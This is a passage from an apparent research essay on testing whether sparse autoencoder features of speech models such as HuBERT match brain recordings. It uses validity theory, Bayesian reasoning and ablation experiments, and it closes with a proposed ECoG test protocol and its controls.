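Psychologists have long had a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Two questionnaires may agree mainly because some people tend to answer "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for evidence of two kinds of validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with an independent measure of the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other traits.

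One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1930s test of social intelligence. It had memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts, and so did a test of general mental alertness. Each social part correlated at least as well with the alertness part of the same type (0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary) as with the other social parts (0.23 to 0.31). They concluded that these results gave no support to social intelligence as a separate ability, although the correlations among the social parts could pass for modest confirmation on their own.

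For a dictionary feature, the trait is whatever the feature is supposed to respond to, and the two methods are the SAE and the brain recording. In an invented example, a researcher uses recordings of single syllables to find three sites in the superior temporal gyrus that respond most to "ay", "ee" and "s". They then correlate each site's response with three HuBERT features during ordinary speech.

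| | "Ay" site | "Ee" site | "S" site |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ay" feature | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| "Ee" feature | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| "S" feature | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Every feature matches its own site best, but the "ay" feature matches the "ee" site almost as well. The table is therefore decent evidence that this feature responds to vowels, or perhaps just to loud sounds, but very weak evidence that it is specific to "ay". If a paper reported only the 0.30, readers could not see this difference in the strength of the evidence.

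Most comparisons of features with the brain have tested only convergent validity. Aparin and colleagues analysed a single EEG electrode, so they could not test whether a vowel feature matched some sites better than others. Guo and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing five kinds of meaning in text models with five brain regions.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted two measures of the same trait to agree more than measures of different traits made with the same method. This criterion is hard to apply here. Neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same tissue and noise, so they may correlate with each other more than with any feature. SAE features have the opposite problem, because training for sparsity discourages them from being active together, whether or not the network itself separates what they represent. Comparisons between the two methods, like those in the table, are therefore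 more useful.

Their last requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same way under every method, is the most relevant to a hierarchy. If "ay" is closer to "ee" than to "s" in the dictionary, it should also be closer among the brain sites. A parent and its child are hard to separate this way, because a general vowel feature is active during every "ay" and will predict an "ay" site fairly well. Other vowels can distinguish them, because they should activate a general vowel site but leave the "ay" site mostly quiet.

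### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the inference, however specific the match. They criticise researchers who conclude that a network works like the brain because it predicts brain activity:

1. If a network does what the brain does, it will predict brain activity.
2. The network predicts brain activity.
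3. Therefore, the network does what the brain does.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a network could predict brain activity for some other reason. Guest and Martin compare a clockwork clock with a digital one. Both show the correct time, but nobody could learn how the digital clock works by opening the clockwork one. Feature validation risks the same fallacy when it reasons that real features would match the brain, these features match the brain, and therefore these features are real.

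They also point out that researchers treat successes and failures differently. An image network may classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone makes changes too small for a person to see. Researchers usually respond by proposing to train the network differently, and seldom conclude that it is unlike human vision. Speech researchers could easily do the same, taking a match as confirmation of the features and blaming a mismatch on noisy recordings.

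Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept that arguments of this form are invalid as deductions but treat them as abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to a possible explanation. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak use of abduction, which picks out hypotheses worth testing, from a strong use, which gives a reason to accept the best available explanation for now. The EEG matches found by Aparin and colleagues are a good reason to test those features further. The strong use requires considering the serious alternatives first, because the best explanation on a short list may still be wrong.

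### How much a match should change belief

Probability theory gives a more exact reply. Before a test, a researcher has some degree of belief that a feature is real, meaning that the network represents and uses it and that it is not an artefact of the SAE. If the feature passes, Bayes' theorem gives the new degree of belief:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real}) + P(\text{pass}\mid\text{artefact})\,P(\text{artefact})}$$

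Suppose that the researcher starts from even odds. The table compares two invented tests.

| Test | Real features that pass | Artefacts that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The lenient test detects nearly every real feature, but passing it is only weak evidence that a feature is real, because most artefacts pass too. Passing the strict test is much stronger evidence, even though that test misses half of the real features. The Bayes factor for a pass, which is the pass rate of real features divided by that of artefacts, is 1.125 for the lenient test and 10 for the strict one.

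The initial probability that a feature is real also matters. If only one feature in ten is real, passing the strict test raises belief from 10% to 53%. Passing a lenient test ten times would raise belief only from 50% to 76%, even if the tests were independent. Ten recordings in which vowels are louder than consonants all share the same possible error, so passing on all ten would raise belief by much less.

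The theorem also implies that passing a test can raise confidence in a claim only if failing it would lower that confidence. This is because confidence before the test is the average of confidence after a pass and confidence after a failure, weighted by the probability of each result.

In a well-known use of this reasoning, brain-imaging researchers often infer from activity in a region that a particular mental process is under way. Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* tested one such inference with a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A region around Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that did not. Activity there raises the probability of language processing from an assumed 50% to only 69%. The Bayes factor is 2.3, and by a common convention anything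 below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions were more selective, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

Guest and Martin warn that making an argument probabilistic does not answer their criticism, because its premises still have to be true. For speech features, the doubtful premise is the assumed rate at which artefacts pass the test of agreement with the brain. Poldrack could estimate the equivalent rate from thousands of earlier experiments, but no such collection exists for SAE features. Researchers would have to measure the rate by putting known artefacts, such as random dictionaries, through the same test.

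### Convergence and common causes

The main reason to expect few artefacts to pass is that brains and networks develop separately, so a direction produced only by the SAE would have no particular reason to appear in a brain. If HuBERT and a listener both develop a feature for "ay", the likely explanation is that dividing speech this way helps any system that has to make sense of it.

Vision research offers some support for this idea. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) took 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. It found a shared set that people could interpret. According to *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, the dimensions that vision networks share are also the ones that best match the human brain. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes more broadly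 that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality.

Part of this convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can inflate their similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those from randomly permuted data, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Agreement between networks on which stimuli are close neighbours remained, but this does little to validate features, because rotating the features leaves every stimulus with the same neighbours.

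In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) explain the remaining agreement differently, arguing that two systems share representations where their inputs, goals and limitations overlap. An umwelt is the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and neither species has the more correct view. On this account, HuBERT and a listener should share some features and not others, and the unshared ones may be just as useful to the system that has them.

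The common-cause objection is more damaging to premise 5. HuBERT and the listener receive the same recording, and "ay" has a distinctive pattern of frequencies that can cause responses in both. Their agreement then shows that "ay" is a real pattern in speech. A defender of convergence could reply that this is what makes a feature natural. That seems right, but the network may not use a natural feature. Even an untrained network preserves patterns in the sound without using them for anything.

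Whisper and the brain are also less independent than they appear. People produce speech for human ears, people wrote the transcripts Whisper learned from, and Whisper's frequency bands follow human judgements of pitch. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and these two systems are moderately independent.

Researchers can weaken the objection by playing the same recording to speakers of different languages. A feature for a Mandarin tone should match the brain responses of Mandarin speakers better than those of English speakers who hear the same sentences. The sound alone could not explain that difference. Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with whole layers, and researchers could repeat it with single features.

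### Real features without a match, and matches without a unique set of features

A feature can be real without agreeing with brain recordings, because it may have no counterpart in any brain. Whisper, for example, might have a feature for "near the end of the 30-second segment" that affects its output, but a listener has no such segments to keep track of. Even if a counterpart exists, a surface electrode may blend its activity with that of thousands of other neurons.

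Agreement with the brain is not sufficient for validation either. Feature 44 shows this for a single feature, and HuBERT and Whisper show it for whole dictionaries. Both models predict cortical activity well, although their dictionaries share only about 3% of their features at layer 12. The layers could predict well whether both dictionaries accurately describe different networks or one or both are largely artefacts. Bosch and colleagues note that models with very different designs and training now often match neural data about equally well, especially when researchers use a flexible mapping between model and brain.

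### Changing the network or the stimulus

Researchers can test whether a network needs what it shares with the brain by removing the shared part. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with the text models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories.

1. They attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict activity in the language regions from the model's activations.
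2. They reversed the training signal that this output sent back into the model. The output kept learning to predict the brain, while the model learned to discard whatever made the prediction possible.
3. They trained the model to predict words at the same time, to preserve its basic language ability.
4. They made a control model in the same way, except that they shuffled the order of the scans so that these no longer corresponded to the text.
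5. They tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and discourse.

The training loss combined the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the error in predicting words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$ is the negative of the average squared correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity. Because the correlation is squared, reversing the signal pushes the correlation towards zero. Without the square, the model could have reduced the score by making predictions that were negatively correlated with the recordings, which would still contain information about the brain.

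The misaligned models did worse than the controls overall, and the difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055), and results were inconsistent with the stories, where the procedure had removed less of the match with the brain. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better, and these did better than the controls in every setting and better than the original models in most.

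They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence. Their results are direct evidence that what a model shares with the brain can affect its abilities, but "necessary" is too strong. Their main score counts how often one model significantly beats the other, so it doesn't measure how much ability the misaligned models lost.

The control also does not rule out that the brain served as just one of several possible measures of linguistic information. Real scans reflect the grammar and meaning of the text, so training a model to discard whatever predicts them will probably remove some of that information. With shuffled scans, there is nothing consistent to discard. Losing linguistic information would hurt the model however researchers had identified it. A tighter control would remove something else, such as word length, until the activations had changed by the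 same amount.

The experiment shows very little about single features, because the extra output could use any mixture of directions in the last layer. Running one fixed dictionary on both the misaligned model and the control would show which features had weakened. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* suggests a more direct approach. It describes training image classifiers while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network, using soft matching, a measure that depends on the individual axes. The same training with brain recordings in place of the reference network could test whether particular directions matter.

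Merlin and Toneva cite work by Moussa and colleagues, who tuned a speech model on brain recordings and improved its performance on tasks that involve meaning. The improvement fits Oota and colleagues' finding that speech networks lack semantic information that the brain has, since the recordings may have supplied some of it. But a feature that appears only after tuning is not evidence about the original network, and the recordings used for tuning can't independently confirm that feature.

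Researchers can test an encoding model's predictions about the brain by changing the stimulus. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, fitted an encoding model to fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences. They used it to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in the language regions, and the sentences did so in new participants. An encoding model that relied on accidental correlations in the original sentences could easily have failed this test. However, the predictions were weighted sums of a language model's activations, and a rotated set of features could have produced the same sums.

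A version for single features would use sounds that strongly activate the "ay" feature but are no louder or longer than sounds that don't. If the response at an "ay" site tracked the feature across these sounds, loudness and duration could not explain the match. Even then, the result would only describe what the site responds to. Finding out whether HuBERT uses the feature requires intervening in HuBERT.

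### A test for a speech SAE

HuBERT's layer 10 would be a sensible place to start, because it matched the superior temporal gyrus best in Li and colleagues' study, and 70% of its dictionary features reappeared when Aparin and colleagues changed the random seed. The recordings should be ECoG, which is precise in both space and time.

1. Train two SAEs on layer 10 with different seeds and keep the features that appear in both. Using speech that no patient will hear, choose 60 that respond to particular phonemes or to groups such as all vowels.
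2. Play single syllables to the patients and record which sites in the superior temporal gyrus respond to which sounds.
3. Publish the predictions before collecting the main data. They should specify which sites each feature will match, which it will not match, and how large a difference counts as a pass.
4. Play new sentences. For each site, fit a model of the acoustic properties alone and another that adds the feature. The feature passes if it improves predictions on held-out sentences, and does so more for its own sites than for the others.
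5. Repeat the analysis with the control dictionaries.
6. Remove each feature from HuBERT and measure the effect on its output.

| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Predictions fixed in advance | Choosing features, sites or thresholds that happen to give a match |
| Rotated dictionary | A match that depends only on the space the features span |
| Random dictionary of the same size | A match that comes from having thousands of candidates |
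| HuBERT's own neurons | Crediting the SAE with a match that the network's original units achieve equally well |
| SAE trained on an untrained HuBERT | A match that needs only the architecture and the sound |
| Loudness, pitch, duration and a cochleagram | A match with a simple acoustic property that accompanies the phoneme |
| Removal from HuBERT | A feature that is present in the activations but has no effect on the output |
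| Another patient's brain | Judging the features by a standard that even a second brain could not meet |

Researchers should treat every control dictionary exactly as they treat the SAE, including selecting from each the 60 features that respond best to phonemes. Otherwise the selection alone would give the SAE an advantage.

Researchers can make the rotated dictionary by rotating all 6,144 directions together, which preserves the angles between them, and then recalculating the strengths with the same sparsity rule. But HuBERT's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a rotated feature could score badly just because it points in a direction where they vary little. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction before the rotation would prevent this.

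The share of control features that pass estimates the pass rate for artefacts. The rate for real features is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of features known to be real. Jia used an implanted signal to check that a strict set of requirements could be met at all. Researchers could use the same idea here by simulating a site that follows a known feature, adding realistic noise, and counting how often the test detects it. If the test detected half of the implanted features and passed 3 of 60 rotated ones, it would have the same rates as the strict test in the Bayesian example.

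To remove a feature, researchers can subtract its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the layer-10 activation and let the last two layers run as usual. Removing the "ay" feature should make HuBERT worse at predicting hidden frames of "ay" and affect "ee" much less. Removing the general vowel feature should affect both, which would be evidence for the parent-child relation in the network. Researchers should compare these effects with those of removing rotated features, matched so that each removal changes the activation by the same amount.

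A small effect would not prove that a feature is an artefact, because HuBERT may have many substitutes for any single feature, as the vowel-removal test suggested. Removing groups of related features together would help address this.

The brain scores and the removals together test premise 5 directly. If the premise holds, then among equally active features, those that match the brain better should also matter more to HuBERT's output. If brain scores and removal effects were unrelated across the 60 features, a match with the brain would not indicate which features HuBERT uses, even if many of them passed step 4.

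The last control in the table gives a reference point for judging the brain scores, because even a second human brain might not come close to the noise ceiling. Researchers can run the same analysis with one patient's sites in place of HuBERT's features and another patient's sites as the target. If an "ay" site in the first patient raises the variance explained in the second by 0.020 and HuBERT's "ay" feature raises it by 0.015, the feature's gain is three-quarters of the site's, although both are small. The analysis should include the same acoustic properties in both cases, because responses in two brains can also agree when both follow loudness.

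Two brains may also fail to match each other, as different Podcast listeners did in Jia's tests. Jia measured the similarity between two recordings' patterns of matches and subtracted the score obtained after shuffling the sites. The result averaged 0.254 between repeated runs in Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from ten people, but only 0.023 between Podcast listeners, with a 95% interval that included zero. If two listeners don't match on a measure, a network's failure to match them on it is uninformative. The Podcast listeners may have been hard to compare partly because surgeons placed the electrodes differently in each patient. Pairing sites by their responses to syllables instead of by their position should make the patients easier to compare.
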